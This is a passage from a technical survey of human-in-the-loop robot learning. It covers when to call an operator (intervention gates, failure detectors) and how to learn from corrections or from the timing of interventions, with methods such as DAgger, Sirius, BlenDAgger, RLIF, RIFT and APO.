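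While the policy has control, the gate searches only a short stretch of each stored run, and this stretch moves forward as the task proceeds. This can reveal a problem that the camera images don't clearly show. Tang and Zhi lowered an object while keeping its appearance on camera similar, so the robot kept missing it. As it retried, the search reached the end of the stored runs, which counts as a failed check, and the gate called the operator in all ten trials. It did so in only three when the moving search was switched off.

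Across seven two-armed tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of corrections with AutoIntervene. It reached 68.6% with a human gate and 56.0% with ten extra full demonstrations per task. The operator controlled the robot for an average of 123 seconds per task with AutoIntervene and 180 with the human gate, not counting time spent watching. The human gate did better on two tasks, transferring a wooden potato and folding a towel, by one attempt in 25 on each.

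Tang and Zhi also moved a box by 5 cm to make the robot's grasp fail. AutoIntervene caught every failure and raised no false alarms in ten normal runs. LazyDAgger, an older gate that predicts how much the policy's actions differ from the person's, caught 40% of the failures and raised false alarms in eight of the ten normal runs. The test covered only one task and one kind of disturbance, so AutoIntervene may not do as well elsewhere.

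### Watching for lost or stalled progress

Reward-DAgger's gate does not look inside the policy at all. A separate model, Robometer-4B, receives the camera images and the written instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate then calculates the Spearman correlation ρ between these estimates and time, which is +1 if progress rises steadily and −1 if it falls steadily. It calls a person if

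(ρ_75 < −0.9 and drop ≥ 0.05) or ρ_225 < 0

where ρ_75 and ρ_225 cover the latest 75 and 225 estimates, and the drop is the fall from the highest of the latest 75 to the current one. The short window detects sudden losses, such as a dropped object. The long window detects a robot that keeps trying without getting anywhere. In the simulations, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds.

Because the signal does not depend on the policy, Li and colleagues could keep these settings fixed while the policy changed. They tuned the settings jointly on four simulated tasks, after finding that settings tuned on one task transferred less reliably.

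They first tested the gate on four long tasks from the LIBERO-10 simulation suite, with a strong policy in place of the human expert. Each of three rounds added 3,000 steps of correction. Success rates improved on all four tasks, and Reward-DAgger finished with the highest rate on two.

In the real-world tests, a person corrected a robot arm running the π0.5 policy for two rounds of 1,500 steps. The tasks were stacking blocks, putting a marker in a cup, moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and removing a towel and a screwdriver from a basket. The table shows results before training and after each round, based on 20 attempts each:

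| Task | Gate | Success (%) | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | Reward-DAgger | 65, 75, 80 | 0.667, 0.731, 0.643 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 65, 70, 55 | 0.606, 0.556, 0.513 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 65, 75, 70 | 0.588, 0.783, 0.600 |
| Marker in cup | Reward-DAgger | 20, 30, 40 | 0.541, 0.533, 0.588 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 20, 25, 25 | 0.526, 0.474, 0.424 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 20, 35, 40 | 0.548, 0.435, 0.478 |
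| Bread in bowl | Reward-DAgger | 35, 40, 45 | 0.594, 0.606, 0.645 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 35, 35, 50 | 0.559, 0.500, 0.526 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 35, 20, 30 | 0.500, 0.346, 0.528 |
| Empty basket | Reward-DAgger | 75, 85, 90 | 0.588, 0.714, 0.769 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 75, 70, 80 | 0.526, 0.486, 0.563 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 75, 70, 80 | 0.545, 0.613, 0.773 |

Only Reward-DAgger improved in every round on every task. ThriftyDAgger finished ahead of it on the bread task, 50% to 45%, and Diff-DAgger tied it on the marker task. Diff-DAgger also had the higher ROHE in three of the twelve comparisons. Each attempt counts for five percentage points, so Reward-DAgger's steady improvement is better evidence than any single lead.

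The ROHE figures are partly hypothetical because, when the gate called for help, an annotator judged whether a person could still have saved the attempt. Several of the ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger scores are below 0.5, which is what a system would score by calling a person at the start of every attempt if that person always succeeded.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts only after a failure has begun to show. That delay is acceptable when a robot misses a grasp, but it is too long if the robot has dropped a glass.

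### Why unfamiliar conditions are the hard case

A system most needs a gate to trigger human intervention in unfamiliar conditions, where many warning signals are least reliable. Policies in an ensemble learn from the same demonstrations, so they can all make the same mistake. A single policy can also be confidently wrong. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image used by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, and its successes fell from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. They also measured how much its actions varied when they slightly altered each image. Within the failed attempts, this variation was no better than chance at identifying the steps just before failure.

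A simple classifier using the network's internal activity did much better, scoring 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on attempts with the same starting positions. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the score fell to 0.689. The classifier also raised 3.3 warnings per attempt under normal conditions, so a supervisor might soon start ignoring them.

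A gate can also flag situations that are new but harmless. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that even successful attempts can look unlike the training data. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from familiar situations should flag about 5% of such situations, but it offers no guarantee in a new kitchen. Different lighting might push every score above the threshold or leave a failing robot's score below it.

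*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a real robot arm that faced new objects, clutter and changed lighting. When the arm ran the π0 policy, a standard detector calibrated on familiar attempts had an F1 score of 0.41. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54, still worse than always predicting failure. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

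Hidden context also makes it harder to decide when a person should step in, because everything may look familiar. In the fridge example, a novelty gate doesn't trigger a request for help, and a progress gate triggers one only after the robot has pulled at the wrong edge for a while. A person who knows the fridge can step in before the first pull.

### How the gate shapes what the system learns

With most of these methods, the system receives corrections only for the moments when the gate gives a person control. In the notation of Kelly and colleagues, the new training data are

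D = {(o_t, π_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1}

where o_t is what the policy observed and π_H(x_t) is what the person did. If the gate misses a failure, the attempt fails and the policy also gets no example of what it should have done. It may then make the same mistake again, just as confidently. In the original DAgger, the expert labels every situation, which avoids this gap. Kelly and colleagues argue, however, that people give worse labels when they are not fully in control.

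A good gate can select moments when corrections are useful for training. Cai and colleagues trained policies from scratch on only the corrections AIM requested. These policies did about as well as those trained on corrections from a method in which the expert watched throughout.

The timing of a takeover also affects what a robot learns. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave an operator a headset that displayed the robot's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds, so the operator could take over before an error. Without the preview, many corrections began after an error and included the movements needed to recover from it. Policies trained on these later corrections made about ten times as many unnecessary recovery movements, even in successful attempts.

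When the policies simply copied the corrections, though, early corrections led to more successes than late ones on only two of the four tasks, with equal results on one and fewer successes on the other. A mixture of early and late corrections beat either kind alone on all four tasks. Late corrections teach a robot how to recover from a mistake, which it will need to do when nobody intervenes in time.

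## Learning by copying what the person did

When a person takes over, the system can record everything they do. The simplest way to learn from this record is to treat it as one more demonstration and train the policy to choose the same actions. Whether this works better than collecting ordinary demonstrations depends on how policies that copy people fail.

### Compounding errors

Plain copying, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy only on situations that the person reached, so a mistake that leads elsewhere makes further mistakes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this as a compounding of errors and give a limit on the damage:

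J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of an attempt, π is the learned policy, π* is the expert's policy, and T is the number of steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error ε is the average probability that the learned policy picks a wrong action in the situations the expert reaches.

Suppose a robot carries a full cup across a kitchen in 200 steps, with an average error of 0.001 per step. Its mistakes cause at most 200² × 0.001 = 40 extra ruined steps per attempt, on average. This worst case occurs when the robot makes all its mistakes on the first step and never recovers. To average 0.001 over 200 steps, it must get the first step wrong in one attempt in five, and it loses all 200 steps in each of those attempts. If the errors fall evenly across the task instead, about 18% of attempts contain a mistake and the average loss is about 19 steps.

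### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing situations by letting the policy make its mistakes while an expert labels them:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task and reaches situations of its own.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have chosen.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
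5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best on validation data becomes the final one.

Ross and colleagues found that leaving the policy in control throughout step 2 often worked better than choosing at random whose action takes effect. On a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed the earlier methods they tested.

If a policy has an error of ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the limit becomes

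J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u, like the H of Swamy and colleagues, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the kitchen example, the extra cost is now at most 0.2 × u. If the expert can always steady a wobbling cup at a cost of five steps, that comes to 1. If the robot can drop the cup, u may be as high as 200, and the limit is 40 again. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger achieves this kind of guarantee, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T.

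The comparison between 40 and 0.2 × u makes DAgger look slightly better than it should. In the formula for plain copying, ε is the error in situations the expert reached, while in the formula for DAgger it is the error in situations the policies reached, including awkward ones that may be harder to learn. Even with ten times the error, the limit for DAgger would be only 2 × u. Both formulas assume that the robot later works under the same conditions as in training, so they give no guarantee for a new kitchen.

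### When plain copying is enough

For years, the gap between T² and T was the standard theoretical argument for collecting corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is often much smaller than it looks. They study plain copying with the usual −log π training objective. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then

shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

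Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest total reward an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task affects the guaranteed limit on the shortfall only through R. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T and this limit grows in proportion to T, not T².

The proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. The policy and the expert go through the same situations until the policy first departs from what the expert would do. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an attempt is therefore the same whichever is acting, and the policy can lose at most R in any attempt where they disagree.

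This is consistent with the figure of 40, which is calculated for a given error per step. The older analysis also assumes that this error depends only on the number of demonstrations, so the chance of a mistake somewhere rises with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues show that, with the same number of demonstrations, this chance need not rise for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot policies do.

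They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this in general, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Their experiments fit the theory. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the shortfall of the copied policies did not grow, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

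The main condition is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The experiments met this condition by design, because the learners were neural networks with the same architecture as the experts. When the person correcting a robot knows a fact hidden from the robot, such as which way a fridge opens, this condition fails, and so does the theorem's assumption that the learner observes the full situation.

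Foster and colleagues identify other cases where interaction helps. In one, the task has two steps. The expert's behaviour in the first step is very complicated, but a mistake there is easy to correct in the second. Plain copying needs many demonstrations to learn the complicated step, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction in a few attempts. Similarly, a robot might not need to reproduce exactly how a person sets down a cup if it can learn to nudge a badly placed one back from the edge of the table.

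In another case, a learner can discover the right behaviour immediately by deliberately entering a situation that the expert never visits. DAgger does not explore in this way, so it gains nothing. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, though they expect interaction to help in practice on some problems. The length of a task is thus a weak reason to collect corrections. A better reason is that the demonstrations lack something the policy needs, such as examples of recovery.

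### Copying only the takeovers

HG-DAgger changes the second and third steps of the loop so that only the actions a person takes while in control are added to the training data. DAgger's guarantee does not apply to HG-DAgger, because it depends on labels for every situation the policy reaches.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The policy received the car's position and the distances to nearby cars instead of camera images. It first trained on 10,000 actions from a human driver, and each of five further rounds added about 2,000. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger and plain copying, and had fewer collisions and road departures per metre.

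Plain copying received the same number of additional actions, so this result is evidence that corrections can be more useful than ordinary demonstrations. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver felt a lag in the steering and gave worse labels. In the test, all the policies drove through the same eight random arrangements of parked cars. The road and the type of obstacle were the same as in training, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

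### Weighting corrections in Sirius

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does by itself, including long stretches that go well. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present Sirius, which keeps these stretches but gives different parts of the record different weights. It sorts each step into one of four classes: full demonstrations, corrections, ordinary autonomous steps, and the autonomous steps just before a takeover. Training then minimises

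−w(c) · log π(a | s), with w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where s is the situation, a is the recorded action, P(c) is the share of the data in class c and P*(c) is the share it should have. Corrections always get half of the total weight. Demonstrations keep their original share, the steps before a takeover get nothing, and ordinary autonomous steps get the rest. In a made-up dataset, the weights might come out like this:

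| Class | Share of the data | Share after weighting | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Ordinary autonomous steps | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Steps just before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The last class covers the 15 steps, or about two seconds, before each takeover. The operator took about that long to react on average, so the robot had probably already gone wrong during these steps. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) explain in the journal version that they keep the ordinary autonomous steps because these make training more stable, and that removing them would turn Sirius into HG-DAgger.

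Researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a wrench on a hook, and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each policy started with 30 to 80 demonstrations. Three rounds of corrections followed, each with a third as many human actions as the demonstrations, so the corrections and demonstrations ended up contributing equal numbers of human actions. Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks, beating the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot.

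One of those earlier methods also gives corrections half the weight but puts everything else into a single class. Liu and colleagues attribute Sirius's advantage to its finer distinctions. In simulation, removing the special treatment of any class made the policy worse. Performance peaked when corrections had half the weight, since a lower weight makes too little use of them and a higher one leaves the policy with less varied data.

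Corrections also helped in deciding which records to keep. In the nut task, Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 of more than 3,000 attempts and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on all the attempts, and it learned twice as fast. Of the five ways to choose what to discard, only this one performed as well as keeping the full memory.

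The real-robot results come from a single training run per method, with 32 trials each and one operator per task. The comparisons show that weighting improves learning from corrections, but they do not show that corrections were a better use of the operator's time than additional demonstrations, because no policy was given additional demonstrations instead. The test conditions were also familiar from training. For example, the coffee pod started somewhere in the same 16 cm square in both.

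Operators intervened less with each round of retraining, but the size of the drop depends on the method and its starting intervention rate. In *ARMADA* (2025), the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA began with more interventions. *ARMADA* also provides an example of a stricter test, collecting data for a towel-folding policy in three scenes and evaluating the retrained policy in a fourth.

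### When control jumps at handover

Copying a correction only helps if the correction is good, and people have difficulty making good ones in the first moments of a takeover. For example, a robot hand may be gripping a drill while the operator's hand, in a sensor glove, is open. If the robot suddenly copies the operator's pose, it opens its fingers and drops the drill, and the recording then contains a failure that the takeover caused.

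Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their system, HandITL, ignores the absolute pose of the operator's hand and transfers only its movement since the takeover began:

change in the robot's fingertips ≈ change in the operator's fingertips since t₀

where t₀ is the moment of takeover. If the operator keeps still, the robot's grip stays as it was. For the arms, HandITL adds the operator's wrist movements to the movements that the policy has planned, and this addition fades away when the operator stops moving.

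In a task with a bread clip, the sudden change in the hand's commands was 99.8% smaller with HandITL than with direct switching. Operators also handled objects better with HandITL after taking over. They took an average of 42.8 seconds to pick up and place a set of parts, compared with 52.9 seconds with direct control. They retried a grasp once in ten trials, compared with eight times with direct control. Direct control was better for pressing the trigger of a drill, where operators succeeded in all ten trials, compared with eight using HandITL.

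Li and colleagues compared corrections with ordinary demonstrations. They trained a policy on 20 hours of demonstrations of three long two-handed tasks, then added either one hour of new demonstrations or one hour of recordings with corrections. The corrections led to scores 19% higher on average, while the extra demonstrations brought little improvement. The policy generally did best when the operator only nudged the robot instead of taking over completely.

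The hour of recordings included stretches when the robot worked alone, so the person steered for less than an hour but had to watch throughout. Each score comes from only ten attempts per task. The tests covered only the three tasks in which people had corrected the robot.

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar remedy for the arm. The operator holds a marked cube that a camera tracks, and the system records the positions of the cube and the arm at takeover. From then on, the arm follows the cube's movement relative to those positions. A glove controls the robot's fingers. DexHiL also gives corrections half the training weight, as Sirius does, and keeps only the part of each corrected attempt after the last takeover.

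The robot learned to pull a tissue from a pack and to pick up a plush toy. The initial policy had 30 demonstrations per task, and each round added ten corrected attempts or ten more demonstrations. The table shows successes in 20 trials:

| Task | Added data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Corrections, weighted | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| | Corrections, unweighted | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
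| | Demonstrations | 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Plush toy | Corrections, weighted | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| | Corrections, unweighted | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Corrections worked clearly better than the same number of demonstrations when training gave them extra weight. Without the extra weight, they were barely better on the tissue task and worse on the toy task. Corrections are short and rare, so they may have little effect unless training emphasises them.

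Han and colleagues also report that DexHiL reduced human work from 20 minutes to 13. The 13 minutes match 10 seconds for each demonstration and 3 seconds for each correction, which leaves no time for watching the robot. If the operator had to watch for more than seven minutes, DexHiL took more than 20 minutes of human work. The tests again used only the two tasks that people had corrected.

### Sharing control instead of switching

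BlenDAgger, which Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, propose as an alternative to HG-DAgger, never needs to switch fully from policy to person. During an intervention, the robot carries out a mixture of the two actions:

a = (1 − α) · a_person + α · a_policy

The policy's share, α, is high when the two actions point in similar directions, the situation resembles the training data and the person pushes gently. If the person pushes hard in another direction, α falls towards zero and the person gains full control. The system calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths it over time. α averaged about one half. The mixed action is also the label the policy learns from.

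Experienced operators collected corrections over five rounds. After the last round, the policies trained with BlenDAgger had these success rates:

| Task | BlenDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Stowing a can in a cupboard (real) | 70% | 40% |
| Scooping almonds into a bag (real) | 50% | 15% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 27% | 19% |
| Putting food in a microwave to thaw (simulated) | 12% | 5% |
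| Picking and placing a lemon (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

Changes of control were 57% smoother with BlenDAgger, and the corrected movements stayed closer to the training data. Both methods smoothed the start of an intervention in the same way, so Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixing. The exact formula for α matters less. After three rounds of the coffee task, a fixed half-and-half mixture succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 27% for the full method and 5% for HG-DAgger.

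Fourteen novices also tried both methods. They finished tasks faster with BlenDAgger, although they did not find it smoother. Policies trained on their corrections improved less than those trained on the experienced operators' data. With HG-DAgger, the novices' corrections reduced success on the almond task to zero, so copying poor corrections can be worse than not learning from them.

In all five tasks, the robot faced the same objects and scenes in training and testing, and only positions and angles varied. Mixing the person's action with the policy's may also be a disadvantage in unfamiliar conditions. The mixed action is weaker evidence about a hidden fact, such as the position of a fridge's hinge, than the person's own action, because part of it comes from a policy that lacks that information.

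### Repairing mistakes without avoiding them

The main objection to copying corrections is that a policy may learn to repair its mistakes but not to avoid them. People usually take over after something has started to go wrong, so their actions show the robot how to recover but not what it should have done earlier. A robot that copies these actions might pull at the left edge of the fridge every time, fail, and then move smoothly to the right edge.

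Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may come too late. Whatever the cause, a person can rescue the attempt by grasping the cup again. A policy that copies the second grasp learns nothing about why the first one failed. DexHiL makes this more likely by discarding everything before the last takeover.

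The headset experiment in the previous section supports the objection, since late corrections taught policies to make unnecessary recovery movements. Kelly and colleagues found evidence against it. Their policy had fewer collisions as training went on, and in the last round it needed so little help that the driver supplied fewer corrections than planned. Someone who steers back towards the middle of the lane repairs a small error before it leads to a crash, so copying such repairs can teach a policy to avoid more serious failures if people step in early enough.

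The objection therefore matters more when u, the harm from a single mistake, is larger. Pulling a fridge door a second time takes a few seconds, so a robot that reliably recovers is nearly as useful as one that gets it right first time. But a robot can't recover from dropping and breaking a glass. For mistakes like this, the most useful part of a takeover may be the person's judgement that the robot was about to go wrong. Sirius uses this judgement only to leave the preceding steps out of training, which stops the policy from copying them but doesn't teach it that they were bad. Other methods penalise those steps directly.

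## Learning from the fact that someone stepped in

Suppose a safety driver brakes hard just before a self-driving car would have hit something. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid getting so close. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that the decision to step in can teach a policy more than the actions that follow. People can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well, and *Q-OIL* found that real people's corrections of robots are less than ideal.

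### An intervention as a penalty

RLIF stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback. It gives the policy this reward at each step t:

r_t = −1 if a person steps in at step t + 1, otherwise 0

The policy with the highest total reward is then the one that people interrupt least. The penalty applies to a single step, but a value function carries it back to the earlier situations that led there, so the car can learn to slow down well before the driver would have to brake. Nobody has to write a reward for the task, and the person's actions need not be good. But the timing of interventions must be informative, because the method assumes that people are more likely to step in when the policy is doing badly.

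Luo and colleagues tested this assumption with simulated supervisors that used one network to judge the policy and another to act. In a walking task where a good expert scores 100, one supervisor scored only about 20 when it acted alone. A policy trained on the supervisor's interventions with RLIF scored 103, while one trained with HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's actions, scored 12. When the same supervisor stepped in at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19, so the timing accounted for most of the improvement. With a supervisor that both judged and acted poorly, RLIF scored 34.

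Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V* is the total reward of the best policy, V_ref that of the policy the supervisor judges by, and V_exp that of the supervisor's own behaviour. δ is the margin of error the supervisor tolerates, ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's two policies, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A mediocre driver with good judgement can therefore train a policy that drives better than they do. However, the proof assumes that the supervisor compares the values of actions in every situation and usually steps in when the difference exceeds δ.

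A real person supervised a robot arm on two tasks, starting with five imperfect demonstrations of each. After six rounds, or 20 minutes, the robot fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20. The operator stepped in whenever the robot seemed to be doing poorly, which gave it a lot of information about the task, but many supervisors are less demanding.

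### Many ways to avoid an intervention

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what can happen with a less demanding supervisor. In a simulation, a spacecraft has to land on the moon, and a supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learns to stay in the air and never land, which solves the problem it was given because the supervisor never has a reason to stop the craft there.

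To analyse this, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The distributions that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in when the system takes action a in situation s, a policy's intervention rate is

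I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

This is a weighted sum, so the policies with the lowest rate make up a face of the polytope. The face can be a corner, which is a single policy, or an edge or facet, which contains many.

The informativeness of a supervisor depends on how much the policies on this face differ in their true reward r*, which the learner does not know:

gap = max Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) · r*(s, a)

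The maximum covers every pair of policies d and d′ on the face, and a smaller gap means a more informative supervisor. If the supervisor steps in whenever the system departs from the single best action, only one policy remains and the gap is zero. A supervisor who stops only one bad action in one situation leaves almost every policy available. With the moon-landing supervisor, the face contains both a policy that lands perfectly and one that hovers forever.

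All policies on the face have the same intervention rate, so something other than the interventions must determine which one the system learns. In RLIF, this is a small bonus for varied actions, which its reinforcement learning algorithm adds to encourage exploration. As the bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF approaches the policy that acts as randomly as it can without causing interventions. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no selection rule works for every task, because whichever policy a rule picks from the face, some reward makes another policy on the face better.

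### Staying close to the prior policy

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the prior policy to choose, since it usually contains information about the task that the interventions lack. RIFT looks for a policy that causes few interventions and changes the prior policy's behaviour as little as possible. It maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · D_KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ) ]

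where π₀ is the prior policy and ω sets the cost of departing from it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities.

A single-decision example shows how RIFT differs from pure avoidance. Suppose the prior policy π₀ lands with probability 0.4, hovers with probability 0.1 and crashes with probability 0.5, and the supervisor stops every crash and nothing else. The best policy under RIFT then gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω). Pure avoidance with a bonus for varied actions follows the same formula without π₀.

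| | Land | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| RIFT, ω = 0.2 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| RIFT, ω close to 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pure avoidance, bonus close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The interventions remove the crash, but landing remains four times as likely as hovering under RIFT because that was the ratio under the prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues test their policies by having them take their most likely action at each step, so the RIFT policy in this example would land every time. Pure avoidance gives no reason to prefer landing to hovering.

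Over a longer task, RIFT also makes an action unlikely if it causes no intervention itself but leads to a situation where one is unavoidable. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than the prior policy, and has a strictly lower one if any improvement is possible. The guarantee covers only the intervention rate, which a policy can lower without doing the task better.

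Engineers also have to be careful about how they record a stop. If the training program treats it as the end of the task, the policy loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. In one test, this alone taught a policy to avoid interventions above all else, even though interventions carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT instead treats a stop as a break in the recording and still counts the estimated value of the situation that came next.

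### Weak and delayed signals

In the moon-landing simulation, RIFT learned to land under the same supervisor that led RLIF to stay in the air. RIFT also did better than RLIF in two simulated robot tasks, walking and running. In the running task, RLIF learned to bounce up and down while moving forward slowly. Pronovost and colleagues varied how large a mistake had to be before the supervisor stepped in. RIFT's advantage was greatest when the supervisor tolerated large mistakes and the prior policy was good, as the theory predicts.

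A late stop is a weaker signal because the penalty applies to actions that may have had nothing to do with the problem. When stops were immediate, RLIF succeeded in 62% of landings and RIFT in 99%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%.

RIFT still succeeded in 95% of landings when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that should have triggered a stop, compared with 20% for RLIF. False alarms did more harm than missed interventions, since each one ended an attempt and kept the policy from learning from the rest of it. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of otherwise successful attempts, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

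RIFT can still fail in ways the supervisor doesn't check for. When one supervisor checked only the craft's horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground. In another test, the supervisor stopped even some descents an expert would have made. RIFT policies then learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. So a system that stays close to its prior policy can still learn new behaviour when the old behaviour causes interventions.

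Pronovost and colleagues simulated every supervisor in these experiments, using either a network trained on the true reward or a fixed rule about speed and position. Each policy trained for 2.5 million steps. A person would have to watch for about 69 hours to supervise one policy at ten steps per second, the rate of Luo and colleagues' robot.

People also decide differently from these supervisors. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into holes. A model that used several features of the robot's motion over time predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency of the robot's path. People's decisions depended on what the robot had done earlier as well as its current position, whereas φ(s, a) in the theory depends only on the present step.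 Many people also waited until the task was nearly over to correct the robot. The timing of a correction, combined with its first movement, still helped to predict where the person wanted the shape to go, except when the analysis included the latest corrections.

### When the prior policy is a poor guide

RIFT depends on the prior policy containing information that the interventions don't provide. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention signal alone. It succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. A prior policy that chooses all actions with equal probability also adds no information, and RIFT is then equivalent to RLIF.

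In unfamiliar conditions, relying on the prior policy can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the craft has to land in a strong wind that its training did not include, and the prior policy lands with probability 0.05, hovers with probability 0.15 and crashes with probability 0.8. If the supervisor again stops only crashes, RIFT tends towards landing 25% of the time and hovering 75%, so a craft that always takes its most likely action never lands. Pure avoidance still gives 50/50.

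RIFT also can't introduce an action that the prior policy has ruled out. If π₀(a | s) is zero, any use of that action makes the divergence infinite, so Pronovost and colleagues assume the prior policy gives every action nonzero probability. A robot that is almost certain fridges open from the left could meet this condition and still need many interventions before it tried the right edge.

A stricter supervisor can make up for a poor prior policy. If the person in the windy example also stops the craft whenever it hovers, landing is the only option left, and both methods learn it. People therefore need to supervise more closely in unfamiliar conditions, where they may be less sure what the system should do. All the RIFT experiments used the same simulated environment to train the prior policy and for the interventions, so they don't show how well the method works after a distribution shift.

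### Learning which actions led to the intervention

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both the timing of a takeover and the person's corrections to improve VLAs. They call the method Action Preference Optimization (APO) in the NeurIPS version, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*.

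APO labels the ten actions before each intervention as undesirable, and the person's corrections, the demonstrations and the robot's other actions as desirable. Many methods of training language models on human preferences compare a better and a worse answer to the same question. Such pairs are hard to collect from a robot, which rarely gets to try two actions in exactly the same situation, so APO uses one label per action instead.

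It first measures how much more likely an action a has become, given the observation o, than it was at the start of the training round:

r(o, a) = log( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o) )

Here π_ref is the policy from the start of the round, which has a similar role to the prior policy in RIFT. Each action then receives a score v, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

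v = λ_D · σ(r − z₀) for a desirable action

v = λ_U · σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable action

The term z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and π_ref. Training minimises the loss

L = E[−v]

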